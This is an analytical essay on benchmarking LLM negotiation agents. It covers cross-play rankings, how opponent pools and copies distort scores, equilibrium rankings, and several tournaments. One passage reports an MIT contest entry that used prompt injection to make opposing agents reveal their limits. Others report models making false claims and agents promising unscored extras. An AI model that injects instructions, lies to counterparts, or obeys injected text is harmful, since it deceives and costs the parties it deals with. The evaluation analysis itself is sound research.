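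With the harness, ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh on multi-issue games, and Grok 3 Mini from eleventh to eighth. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harness helps weaker models catch up where they struggle to reason about several issues together. The self-play results support this. Six models created significantly less joint surplus than pairs of MBA students, who averaged 87.4%, when they played without the harness, but none did with it.

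ERNIE-4.5 improved less than its rise in rank suggests, because with the harness the models in seventh to twelfth place have nearly identical scores, and a small gain can move a model up five places. In IP License, ERNIE-4.5 was twelfth both times, although its score moved closer to the others'. In the single-issue game, it stayed last and fell further behind.

Some models did worse with the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from ninth to twelfth. It calculated its own payoff correctly in 57% of multi-issue deals, down from 80% without the harness, perhaps because the extra notes made its context longer.

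The rankings from the three games were somewhat more similar once every model planned. The rank correlations rose to 0.43 between the two multi-issue games, and to 0.41 and 0.16 between Service Quote and each of them. With 13 models, the increase could be chance, but we would also expect it if some of the original interaction came from models that could plan but didn't unless told to.

### Creating value and claiming it

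Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the weakest self-play results, with 80.0% of the possible joint surplus, yet it ranked first against other models on multi-issue games. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst self-play result and ranked fifth. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between joint surplus in self-play and multi-issue rank against other models is only 0.16.

Cross-play rewards a model for its share of the surplus, however small the total. An agent that takes 59% of a deal worth 80% of the maximum surplus gets 47% of the maximum. An agent that takes half of a deal worth 96% gets 48% but ranks well below the first. A company that wants profitable contracts should therefore ask how much surplus each model gets, as well as its share.

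The harness made Opus better at creating value, raising its joint surplus in self-play to 90.3%. It apparently also made Opus worse at claiming value, since its rank in Hire Talent fell from first to eighth, though part of that fall reflects opponents that were also planning.

Negotiators that won high shares sometimes behaved in ways a company might not want. A language model judged how often each negotiator made false factual claims. In multi-issue deals, the side that lied more tended to get a larger share and the side with the better reputation tended to get a smaller one, though each effect was only about 2 percentage points per standard deviation. The rate of lying also varied by game. The judge found 6 lies per 100 messages from o4-mini-high in multi-issue games and 47 in the price game, where claims about costs and rival quotes are hard to check.

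### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues also had students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In Main Street, a single-issue property sale, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus on average over 68 completed deals. GPT-5 did better than the students both with and without the harness.

However, GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. In Service Quote, role alone produced a 62 to 38 split between equal models. Main Street is a different game, and its role effect could be smaller or even favour the seller, but without sessions with the roles reversed, nobody can say how much of GPT-5's advantage was skill.

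The Hire Talent sessions fixed this by assigning roles at random. The students had just received coaching on multi-issue bargaining, and GPT-5 had the harness. Across 40 deals, the students got 54% of the surplus, with a 95% interval from 45% to 63%, so neither side was clearly better. A large difference in either direction is unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Both samples exclude failed talks, which made up about 8% of sessions.

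### Buyers, sellers and the width of the zone

A model's rank can change with its role, even within a single game. Ríos and colleagues had six models play NegotiationArena's price game, where the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) runs from 40 to 60. Each model played 120 games in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. An average over both roles would rank it somewhere in the middle, which wouldn't help a company choose a model only for buying.

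They then varied the width of the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) from 10 to 90 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each bargain with copies of themselves. The seller did better in narrow zones and the buyer in wide ones, with the switch at a width of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini.

This is probably because a seller sets its price from its own cost and can't see how much more the buyer would pay. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 usually ends up with a price near 70. The seller gets 86% of the surplus from a buyer whose limit is 75, but only 38% from one whose limit is 120. Selling would look easy in a benchmark with narrow zones and hard in one with wide zones. Since these were self-play games, they show that the advantage moves between roles, but not whether the two models would swap ranks.

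In another 100 self-play games per model, with random costs and limits, the seller's opening offer predicted the final price, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency for a first number to pull later ones towards it. Opening offers also clustered at round numbers, especially 50, whatever the seller's cost.

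The correlations probably overstate the effect. Ríos and colleagues express the opening offer and the final price as fractions of the distance from the seller's cost to the buyer's limit, and this alone makes the two fractions move together. Suppose the buyer's limit is 70, the opening offer is 50 and the final price is 45. If the seller's cost is 20, the fractions are 0.60 and 0.50. If the cost is 40, they fall to 0.33 and 0.17, although neither price has changed. A cleaner test would use a script to make random opening offers and measure how much the final price changes with them.

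### Does a stronger position bring a better price?

Negotiators with good alternatives and plenty of time should get better terms than desperate ones. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this with a house sale in which the seller needs at least $225,000 and the buyer can pay at most $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 bargained with a copy of itself.

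In the basic version, people in an earlier experiment had settled at a median of 230,000 dollars, the midpoint of the bargaining range. The median for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini was 225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Shah and colleagues then wrote six versions in which one or both sides were in a strong or a weak position. With details of the house included, GPT-4o-mini's median price was 225,000 in all six, and GPT-4.1-nano's was 235,000 in five. The prices o4-mini negotiated did change, but often in the wrong direction. Its buyers paid 235,000 both when they were in a strong position and when the seller was desperate.

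The prompts explain some of this. The printed buyer prompts give a target price of $225,000, so a buyer that opened there was following instructions. The limits also stayed the same in every version, so it is unclear how far the price should have moved. Still, a buyer with several other houses to choose from has no reason to pay its maximum.

A fixed price can distort a ranking because it can look like skill. In this game, GPT-4.1-nano would seem brilliant if tested only as a seller and hopeless if tested only as a buyer. An evaluator can catch this by including pairs of games that differ only in which side has the stronger position, then checking whether each model's price moves in that side's favour.

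### Evidence for a general skill

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that success doesn't depend entirely on the game. In the experiments of Ríos and colleagues, it was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents both as a buyer and as a seller. It also did best as the proposer in the ultimatum game, where it kept an average of $83 out of $100 against GPT-4.1 mini, and it consistently came out ahead when it moved first in the resource-exchange game. One narrow strategy is unlikely to work in all three games. But the scores reward only value claiming, so they can't show whether Gemini was also good at creating value.

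Newer models provide stronger evidence. Shadarevian and colleagues built six more games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation over a four-issue contract, and ran ten of their models in each. The ranking from the 50 card games predicted the ranking in each new game, with rank correlations from 0.66 to 0.88, and the correlation was 0.95 when the six were combined. In the negotiation, it predicted what models earned for themselves (0.82) better than the joint surplus they created (0.54). All but one of the deals worse than the acceptor's BATNA came from the five weaker models.

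General capability doesn't seem to explain why the card-game ranking correlates with the results on the six new games. Those results had a rank correlation of 0.72 with LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer. After controlling for LMArena, the card-game ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the results, though with only ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

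The contrast with PieArena may come largely from the choice of models. The PieArena models were all released in 2025, and most had to pass the same screening, while this group ranges from Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, to GPT-6 Astra. Astra will usually rank above Llama in different games, but the order of models of similar strength varies more. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in both the market and the negotiation, but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games. A company choosing between two leading models would still need to test them on the kind of contract it negotiates.

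## Vary the opponents

In cross-play, a model's score is an average over the opponents it faced. A purchasing agent that came first against a dozen other models may have gained most of its lead against two or three that gave in easily, and a company whose suppliers don't give in won't get those gains. An evaluator can check for this by changing the opponent pool, which often only requires averaging the existing results differently.

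### How copies change the winner

Suppose three agents negotiate in pairs over how to divide 100 points of surplus. Soft concedes under pressure, Fair holds out for something near an even split, and Hard demands almost everything. Two Hard agents never agree. Hard and Fair split the points evenly in two out of five negotiations and reach no deal in the rest, so each averages 20 points. The table shows the average payoff of the agent in each row.

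| | Against Hard | Against Fair | Against Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Fair | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| Soft | 10 | 45 | 50 |

If the pool contains one of each, and every agent also plays a copy of itself, Fair comes first with 41.7 points, followed by Hard with 36.7 and Soft with 35. Now suppose two more developers enter agents that behave exactly like Soft. Hard's average rises to 58, Fair's to 47 and Soft's to 41, so Hard takes the lead although no agent has changed how it bargains. Adding only one Soft would also put Hard first, with 50 points to Fair's 45, while adding one Hard instead would put Hard last.

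Leaving out self-play has a similar effect. In the pool with one of each, Hard averages 55, Fair 37.5 and Soft 27.5, because Hard no longer faces itself, the only opponent against which it earns nothing. PieArena's tournament, for example, pairs no model with itself.

Fair still ranks above Soft in any pool of these three agents, because it earns more than Soft against every opponent in the table. Only Hard's position is in doubt. Readers can find comparisons like this only if the benchmark publishes the full table of results, with a row for each model and a column for each opponent.

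With that table, an evaluator can also drop one opponent at a time and recompute the averages. With Soft removed as an opponent, Fair still ranks first, with 35 points to Soft's 27.5 and Hard's 10. Removing either Hard or Fair instead puts Hard first. A ranking that changes when one opponent is removed isn't necessarily wrong, but it needs to be reported with that opponent's name.

### Near-copies and easy opponents in real pools

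A pool of opponents can unintentionally fill up with near-copies. Four of the 13 models in PieArena are versions of Grok, and four more are from OpenAI. If models from one developer bargain alike, their shared habits count several times in every model's average.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* has some evidence that models from the same developer share bargaining habits. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over the quantity and price of a supply contract. When each model played a copy of itself, the buyer got 38% to 42% of the surplus with OpenAI's models and 44% to 54% with Google's. The range was much wider for Alibaba's Qwen models, at 53% to 91%, so a shared developer is only a rough sign of shared habits.

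The largest models from the three companies also played each other. Google's model got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen got 27% as a seller. Swapping the buyer and seller in these pairings changed the split of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Using a more capable model within one family had about as large an effect, roughly 17 points.

An easy seller like Qwen raises every buyer's average, which by itself doesn't change the buyers' ranking. The ranking changes if some buyers take more advantage of the easy seller than others, as Hard does with Soft. It can also change in a tournament without self-play, because every model except the easy seller itself can profit from the easy seller.

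An opponent's instructions can matter even more than which developer made the model. The prompts in these supply negotiations told both sides how much each would lose through delay. The sizes of those losses accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in how the parties divided the surplus. A pool therefore consists of models and their prompts, so rewriting the opponents' prompts changes the pool even if the models stay the same.

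Weak opponents can also inflate an agent's score. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports more than 5,000 games among over 30 models in three negotiation settings: dividing items, bargaining over a treaty and agreeing on a shared budget. More capable agents increased the total value of the deals, but they also extracted more from weaker opponents. Capability gaps disrupted the treaty game less than the other two.

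Keeping old entrants in a benchmark's pool makes this year's scores comparable with last year's. But if a new model's lead comes mostly from its results against two-year-old models, that lead will be of little use to a company whose suppliers have switched to newer ones. Reporting average scores separately for old and current opponents would show where the lead comes from.

### Rank agents against an equilibrium

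There is a way to rank agents that ignores copies altogether. It treats the choice of an agent as a game of its own, often called a metagame. *CoopEval* (2026) draws up tables for such a game, in which each of two players picks the language model that will play a social dilemma on their behalf. For negotiation, the procedure has four steps:

1. Have every pair of agents negotiate many times in both roles, and put the average payoffs in a table like the one above.
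2. Find an equilibrium, which is a choice of agents, or a mix of choices, that no player could improve on by switching to another agent.
3. Work out what every agent earns against the opponents in that equilibrium.
4. Subtract this from the equilibrium payoff. The difference is the agent's regret, and the agent with the lowest regret ranks first.

In the example, nobody would choose Soft, because Fair earns more than Soft against every opponent. Once players stop choosing Soft, Hard has nobody to exploit and earns less than Fair against both remaining opponents (0 rather than 20 against Hard, and 20 rather than 50 against Fair). So nobody would choose Hard either, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose Fair and earn 50. Against Fair, Soft earns 45 and Hard earns 20, so regret is 0 for Fair, 5 for Soft and 30 for Hard.

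Adding ten more copies of Soft doesn't change any of these numbers. No player would choose them, so they have no weight in the calculation. If an agent is in the equilibrium, its copies split its weight, and everyone's payoff stays the same.

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a ranking of this kind, called Nash averaging, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It was designed for zero-sum contests, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Siqi Liu and colleagues showed that redundant data can bias Elo ratings, the chess rating system that chatbot leaderboards often use. Their alternative treats evaluation as a three-player game and keeps the ratings stable when someone adds copies.

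### What an equilibrium ranking costs

The method protects against duplicate agents but not missing ones. If nobody had entered Fair, the players could choose only between Hard and Soft. Hard earns 90 against Soft, and Soft earns 10 against Hard, so in two equilibria one player sends Hard and the other sends Soft. In a third, each player picks Hard 80% of the time and Soft 20%, and Hard and Soft both earn 18 points on average.

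The evaluator now has several equilibria and no obvious reason to prefer one. In the mixed equilibrium, Hard and Soft both have zero regret, so they tie. Against an opponent that always sends Soft, Soft's regret is 40, because it earns 50 where Hard would earn 90. Zero-sum contests are easier because all their equilibria give a player the same payoff, but negotiations are not zero-sum, since both sides lose when talks fail.

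If Fair were added back, the mix would no longer be an equilibrium, because Fair would earn 27 against it, well above 18. Low regret therefore means only that no agent entered so far does better.

Estimation error is a more practical difficulty. The equilibrium in the example depends on Fair earning more against Fair (50 points) than Soft does (45). If payoffs in single negotiations have a standard deviation of 25 points and each pairing plays 100 times, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 3.5, and Soft has roughly an 8% chance of appearing to do better.

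Suppose the evaluator mistakenly measures Soft's score in one pairing as 51 instead of 45. The balanced choice now has five Fairs for every Soft. Soft's regret falls from 5 to 0, and Hard's falls from 30 to 19, even though the evaluator measured Hard's results correctly. In a plain average, the same mistake would add 2 points to Soft's score and leave the other two scores unchanged. Equilibrium rankings can amplify an error in one pairing because that pairing helps determine which opponents count.

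More negotiations reduce this error. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale University has announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, though the announcement named neither the models nor the winner. If the negotiations were spread evenly over all pairings of different models, each pairing would have 750 for each assignment of roles. With the standard deviation assumed above, the standard error of each average would be less than 1 point. That is precise enough to rank the five models against each other, but it gives little indication of how they would do against a sixth.

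The biggest drawback is that real counterparts may be nowhere near an equilibrium. If 80% of a company's suppliers behave like Soft and 20% like Fair, Hard earns 76 points per negotiation and Fair earns 54, so Hard's regret of 30 would be a poor reason to reject it. With this mix of two supplier types, Hard does better than Fair whenever more than about 46% of suppliers are Soft.

A company that knows its counterparts should therefore weight the columns of the table by how often it meets each kind of counterpart. The equilibrium is more useful when the company doesn't know whom it will face, or when the other side can react. For example, suppliers that keep losing 90 points out of 100 to the same purchasing agent have a strong reason to replace their own agents.

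### An equilibrium ranking of language models

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli et al., 2025) applies this method to agents that divide a set of items. Each agent values the items differently, so a pair can increase their combined value as well as compete for shares of it. The entrants were nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple scripted strategies, and they played one another in six bargaining games.

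Besides regret, the researchers measured welfare (how well the two sides did together) and envy (whether either side would rather have had the other's share). To account for estimation error, they used bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the recorded negotiations many times, with repeats allowed, and each time rebuilding the payoff table and solving the game again. The spread in an agent's regret across these samples shows how much its rank depends on luck.

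OpenAI's o3-mini performed best. It and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and had the best combination of welfare and fairness. Prompts with more strategic guidance reduced the models' blatant mistakes.

A rigid script called Tough ranked near the bottom, yet no other agent in the pool earned more against Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also exposed weaknesses in Gemini models. Like Hard in the example, Tough does poorly at equilibrium but very well against an opponent that yields. A company that knew its supplier was using Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have done better with this script than with the top-ranked model.

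The results also contained a cycle among models from different providers, so no single order from best to worst fits every pairing. Cycles make averages especially sensitive to copies. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, always by 60 points to 40, and that copies of the same model split the points evenly. With one of each in the pool, all three average 50. If someone enters a second B, A rises to 52.5 and C falls to 47.5, which puts A first. An equilibrium ranking would still correctly tie all three, giving each a regret of zero.

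One of the reinforcement learning agents was trained through self-play and did best against itself, so self-play scores would have overstated its skill. Two copies of an agent can settle into habits that suit each other, such as treating a particular opening offer as reasonable, but a different opponent may not share those habits.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well have learned to deal with a stubborn script. But a mismatch like the one between Tough's rank and its record against one model can occur in any pool where some agents yield to pressure and others refuse, however strong the models are.

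### Search for an opponent that beats the model

A script can be the best response to a model even if nobody has searched for a better one. In an exploitability test, the evaluator searches deliberately by keeping the tested model fixed, trying many different opponents against it and recording its worst result. The opponents can include stubborn scripts, opponents that make extreme opening offers or set false deadlines, and agents trained specifically to beat the model.

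The evaluator should record both sides' payoffs. In the example, Soft's worst result is 10 points, in negotiations where Hard takes 90, so Hard is exploiting it. Hard's worst result is 0, but its opponent also gets nothing. A company would want to avoid both results, but it needs an agent that resists pressure to avoid the first and one that closes more deals to avoid the second.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tests language models against both rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public goods games, where researchers can calculate the equilibrium exactly. The models conceded too much, were swayed by anchors and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

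Part of the evidence there is that the models departed from equilibrium, which doesn't by itself show that anyone can exploit them. In a typical public goods game, four players each have 10 points and choose how much to put in a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally. Each point a player puts in returns only 0.4 to that player, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone keeps 10. If all four depart from equilibrium and put in everything, they get 16 each. Departing is a weakness only when an opponent takes advantage of it, as when three players keep their points and the lone contributor ends up with 4 while the others get 14. The games against adversarial opponents are therefore more convincing evidence.

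A search can prove that a model is exploitable but not that it is safe. Even if a hundred opponents fail to get more than 55% from a model, the next one might. Ranking models by exploitability also requires equal effort to exploit each one, because the model that attackers studied longest will tend to look weakest. Evaluators should test every model against the same scripted opponents and spend the same budget on training new opponents against each.

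### Add rivals for the same deal

Most benchmarks have one kind of opponent, the other party to the deal. A truck owner looking for freight also competes with other truck owners, who may accept less. In their November 2026 tournament, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated a freight market with both kinds of opponent.

Nine negotiating programs, none of them a language model, each played both a shipper with goods to send and a carrier with a truck. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, with six turns per side. A matching procedure then paired them, giving preference to the cheapest carriers and the best-paying shippers. A carrier that had agreed on a price could still lose the job to a cheaper rival and earn nothing.

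The market came in three versions: one with all nine programs on both sides, one with two carriers removed, and one with two shippers removed. The last two versions went through all 36 possible pairs so that no program gained from the choice of which to remove. The table shows six of the nine carriers. Each cell gives the average margin over the route's reference price, followed by the share of negotiations in which the carrier got a job.

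| Carrier | Nine on each side | Two carriers removed | Two shippers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 (imitates another program) | $98.5 (79%) | $111.9 (84%) | $65.1 (62%) |
| RL (reinforcement learning) | $90.4 (62%) | $142.0 (84%) | $40.8 (16%) |
| OPT2 (optimises, tracks offers) | $83.5 (80%) | $113.8 (91%) | $64.4 (69%) |
| OPT (optimises) | $79.8 (79%) | $78.7 (87%) | $75.4 (76%) |
| IS (guesses the shipper's limit) | $71.4 (69%) | $115.2 (82%) | $30.6 (23%) |
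| R (fixed rules) | −$45.8 (93%) | −$18.5 (93%) | −$62.1 (94%) |

With nine carriers and nine shippers, the top four carriers were statistically tied. With two carriers removed, RL beat all eight of its rivals. With two shippers removed, RL's share of jobs fell to 16% and it dropped well behind OPT. The shippers followed the same rules throughout, so the main change was how many carriers competed for each job.

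RL was trained in one-on-one bargaining with no rivals. Its reward for each deal it closed depended on the price, and it had no way to learn that a shipper might agree and then choose someone cheaper. IS doesn't account for this either, since it takes into account only the shipper's limit, and its share of jobs collapsed too.

Scoring by margin per job would have hidden the collapse. Dividing RL's average margin by its share of jobs gives about $146 per job with nine on each side and about $255 with two shippers removed, so RL seems to have improved in the market where it usually got no work.

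Getting jobs consistently doesn't prove skill either. The fixed-rule program got a job at least 93% of the time in all three markets but lost money in each. RL2, a version of RL that trained alongside rivals, also got jobs more than 91% of the time as a carrier but earned only about $29 to $36. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace its low earnings to an input describing the agent's other negotiations. The input never varied during training, so RL2 couldn't learn to use it. As a shipper, RL2 opened by offering about 94% of the most it could pay, and carriers accepted at once.

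Some changes of rank in this tournament are meaningless. ML2 ranked eighth among shippers in the full market of nine shippers and nine carriers, but first when two shippers were removed. In the full market, only 8 of the 36 comparisons between shippers were statistically significant, and RL2 lost all eight. With two carriers removed, none of the comparisons were significant. The eight shippers other than RL2 are effectively tied, and their order is mostly noise.

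De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then entered nine open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each faced three of the programs: R, OPT2 and ML2. Against OPT2 and ML2, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none.

These losses are less independent than they look, because ML2 learned to make offers by imitating OPT2. Counting both partly counts the same loss twice, so near-copies can exaggerate a defeat just as they can inflate an average. The two programs also suited the market's exact rules, while each language model had a single, untuned prompt. The researchers disclose that they work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software. The models tested are far behind the best of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

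Even so, the language models' record depended on the rival. They won four comparisons with R, but two of those wins went to models that seldom got a job. DeepSeek-R1 70B, for example, needed about 92 seconds per answer on the researchers' computer, over the 90-second limit, and got a job in only 3% of its negotiations. It beat R as a carrier because R lost an average of $61 and an agent without a job scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, had the highest average profit of any shipper in this part of the tournament, $1,264 to R's $1,163, though the lead could be due to chance.

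### Is cross-play harder to game?

Zhu and colleagues think head-to-head negotiation is harder to game and to saturate than an exam with a fixed answer key. They add that hiding the test questions, the usual alternative, makes a benchmark less transparent, and the questions can still leak.

PieArena is right that its scores can't saturate the way exam scores can. When agents divide a fixed surplus, the average share is always half, so the whole field can't reach 100%. But models' scores can still bunch together, as they do in the middle of PieArena's table. Relative scores also can't show whether the whole field has improved.

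The claim about gaming is weaker. The best response to a known pool of opponents is close to an answer key. If the games are public and developers can buy access to the other models, they can practice against every opponent as often as they like. Tough's success against Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggests the best response can sometimes be very simple.

Another weakness of cross-play is that entrants can change each other's scores, which students taking an exam can't do. In the example, two Softs moved Hard from second place to first, so a developer who wanted Hard to win could enter two Softs under other names. Benchmarks that use fixed simulated counterparts, such as TERMS-Bench, avoid this problem.

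Fitting a skill rating instead of taking an average doesn't necessarily help. PieArena's rating leaves out failed negotiations, so it would score Hard at 50% against Fair and 90% against Soft. Hard would then rank first even without extra Soft opponents.

A more sophisticated entrant could identify its opponent and adjust. Suppose it plays like Hard against Soft and like Fair against everyone else. In the pool with one of each, it averages 53.3 points, compared with Fair's 41.7. Whether this is skill or gaming depends on how it identifies the opponent. Demanding more when the other side concedes quickly is a valuable skill that should also work against unfamiliar opponents. But if the entrant plays a stored response when it detects a particular model's usual phrases, it loses its advantage as soon as that model changes its style.

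Some designers try to rule out stored responses. In Softmax's *negotiation games*, the arena redraws the pairings, the items and both sides' valuations for every match, and the agents play under anonymous aliases. The aliases prevent an agent from looking up its opponent by name, though writing style or a typical first offer might still identify it. The freight programs OPT and OPT2 vary their offers slightly at random so that a counterpart that watches many negotiations can't easily predict them.

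An evaluator can separate the two abilities by pairing familiar wording with unfamiliar behaviour. A scripted opponent makes the offers, and a language model writes the messages in the style of a model from the pool. An entrant that pushes a stubborn script for concessions because the messages sound like Soft is responding to style, while one that adjusts once the offers show that the opponent won't yield is responding to the opponent's behaviour.

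A simpler check needs only some held-out opponents, which no developer could practise on. They should include new models, the old models with new prompts, and a few scripts. Scores may fall just because the new opponents are tougher, so the warning sign is one entrant falling much further than the others. If most models lose about 4 points and the leader loses 15, the extra 11 points probably came from knowing the old pool.

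## See what people do when they tune agents to win

Held-out games and opponents matter most when developers are trying hard to win. Competitions show what developers do then, because entrants compete for prizes and organisers usually describe the winning entries. Some organisers have also rerun a contest with a different set of agents.

### The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025, 278 people took part in a contest at MIT between language-model negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on the roughly 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so participants could compete only through the instructions they wrote. The organisers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the participant's prompt.

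Participants first practised in a sandbox, where their agents haggled over a used lamp. A preliminary round then tested 254 prompts on the price of a table, a scenario the participants hadn't seen. After getting feedback and practising again, 197 people submitted a final prompt. Each final agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

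The final was less surprising than this suggests. The chair was another household item, and the second sandbox had included a landlord-tenant negotiation. Only the employment contract didn't closely resemble any of the practice scenarios.

The organisers judged the agents on four criteria:

- **Value claimed** was the gain over the agent's BATNA in the price games and its own points in the contracts.
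- **Value created** was the two sides' combined points in the contracts.
- **Counterpart satisfaction** came from a standard questionnaire about fairness, the relationship and the outcome, which the opposing agent filled in.
- **Efficiency** was the number of messages, with fewer being better.

A language model answered the questionnaires, and people might have felt differently. In a separate check on 228 cases, an AI agent read a human negotiator's transcript and answered in that person's place. Its ratings correlated with the person's own at 0.58, so they are a usable but imprecise substitute.

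The overall winner, an agent called NegoMate, used a prompt that made the model write a long private analysis before bargaining. The analysis covered its goals, its walk-away point, the other side's likely priorities and a plan for concessions. NegoMate came first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created.

Another entry, Inject+Voss, instead claimed value through prompt injection. It planted instructions in its messages that led opposing agents to disclose the terms they were prepared to accept. When a counterpart later offered less than it had disclosed, Inject+Voss answered with a stock question from a popular negotiation book. It came second in value claimed but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. The overall ranking balanced the two, which kept the entry from winning. A benchmark that ranked agents only by value claimed would have placed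 it second.

Its designer, Pungas, says in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that he found the method through trial and error and that it won the award for most value claimed. He works for Pactum, which sells negotiation software, and concludes that commercial agents need ordinary code to do the arithmetic and enforce limits.

Some entries used a gentler shortcut: they promised things that the score didn't count. In one transcript, an agent called Therapist 2.0 sold the chair for $126 by promising a cushion with it, although the buyer could have bought a similar chair in a shop for $120. The seller's instructions didn't mention a cushion, and offering one didn't lower its score. Another prompt suggested offering to build the counterpart's website for free. A real company would have to keep its agent's promises or break its word.

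### Why warm agents did well

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). Across all negotiations, warmer agents claimed more value, created more value and left their counterparts more satisfied. But in the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points. They still claimed more value overall because they closed more deals. Dominant agents got more out of each deal but were less likely to reach one.

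An agent called The Art of the Deal, which was prompted to win by ruthless means, shows how a deal can fail. It was selling the chair and could otherwise sell it to a shop for $40. A buyer eventually offered $120, the most the buyer had any reason to pay, which would have given the agent the entire $80 surplus. The agent held out for $140 and earned nothing because the buyer left.

The published averages show how much a higher deal rate was worth. In the rental negotiation, 63% of talks succeeded, and a failure still gave each side 500 points. The averages imply an average of about 2,720 points per completed deal. An agent that raised its deal rate to 73% could therefore accept 11% fewer points in each deal and still have the same overall score. The same agent would look worse than average on a score that left out failed talks.

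The value creation scores, meant to measure how well agents could increase the total value of a deal, also seem to have depended mostly on the deal rate. In the employment negotiation, agents' averages ranged from 2,457 to 3,772 joint points, and their deal rates ranged from 44% to 84%. If the agent with the lowest average also had the lowest deal rate, and the agent with the highest average had the highest, both agents' completed deals were worth about 4,300 joint points. Consistent with this, the study found that warmth made no significant difference to the value created among completed deals.

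The link between warmth and success is also only a correlation. People who wrote friendly prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, and some cold prompts were bad for unrelated reasons. For example, the full text of one was "Be the worst negotiator possible".

Still, participants apparently misjudged what would work. The 157 who entered both rounds wrote colder, more dominant prompts on average after seeing how their first agents had done. That probably helped them claim value within a deal, but it worked against them on most of the organisers' measures. People who tune agents by hand may fail to raise even the score they are aiming at.

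### Is exploiting another agent a skill?

It may seem unfair to treat Inject+Voss as a flaw in the test, since finding the other side's weaknesses is arguably part of negotiating well when both sides are machines. Human negotiators look for weaknesses too, and companies increasingly use software to bargain for them. If the right prompt makes the opposing agent disclose its limit, an agent that can write that prompt earns more money.

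The objection holds for value claiming in that contest, but the advantage depends on the counterpart. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognise the planted request as inappropriate, and that developers can build agents that resist it. In MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), Vaccaro likewise distinguishes tactics that work on AI agents from those that work on people.

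Suppose an injecting agent gets 70% of the surplus from counterparts that are vulnerable to the injection and 30% from the rest, while an ordinary agent gets 50% from both. The injecting agent does better only if more than half of its counterparts are vulnerable. In the MIT contest, all 196 opponents ran on the same model at the same settings, which is about as favourable as conditions could be for such an attack. Newer models may well resist it, and a supplier that loses money to it has a strong reason to fix its agent.

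The result may also reflect Pungas's skill more than his agent's. He tried several approaches, dropped those that failed and found one that worked. He could presumably do the same against next year's models. But his entry was a fixed prompt, so a company that buys the agent doesn't get his ability to find a new approach when the old one stops working.

An evaluator can report the result properly without settling the argument. It can run the same agents once against ordinary counterparts and once against counterparts that keep their limits private no matter what a message tells them to do. If an agent leads only against the ordinary counterparts, a buyer can estimate how many of its suppliers resemble them and decide whether it wants an agent that deceives its suppliers.

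### Tournaments before language models

The MIT contest took its format from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited experts around 1980 to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

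A simple program, tit for tat, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Axelrod worked out that a more forgiving version, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won if anyone had entered it. After he published this analysis, someone entered the forgiving version in his second tournament. It came 24th out of more than 60, because the new field included programs that exploited forgiveness. Tit for tat won again, and it also won five of six hypothetical reruns in which Axelrod changed the mix of programs.

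In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton won an anniversary contest in the same game by entering some 60 programs that recognised each other through a coded sequence of opening moves. Most of them then cooperated while a chosen partner defected and collected 5 points a round. Against outsiders, these programs defected to hold down rivals' scores. Southampton's chosen programs took the top three places, and many of the team's other entries finished near the bottom.

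The MIT contest's organisers made this kind of collusion harder by accepting one final prompt per person and hiding each agent's nickname from its counterparts, although two friends could still agree on a code phrase.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has had determined entrants every year since 2010. In 2025 it drew 42 teams, according to *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026). Its organisers have tried various ways to stop entrants from tuning their programs too closely to the test.

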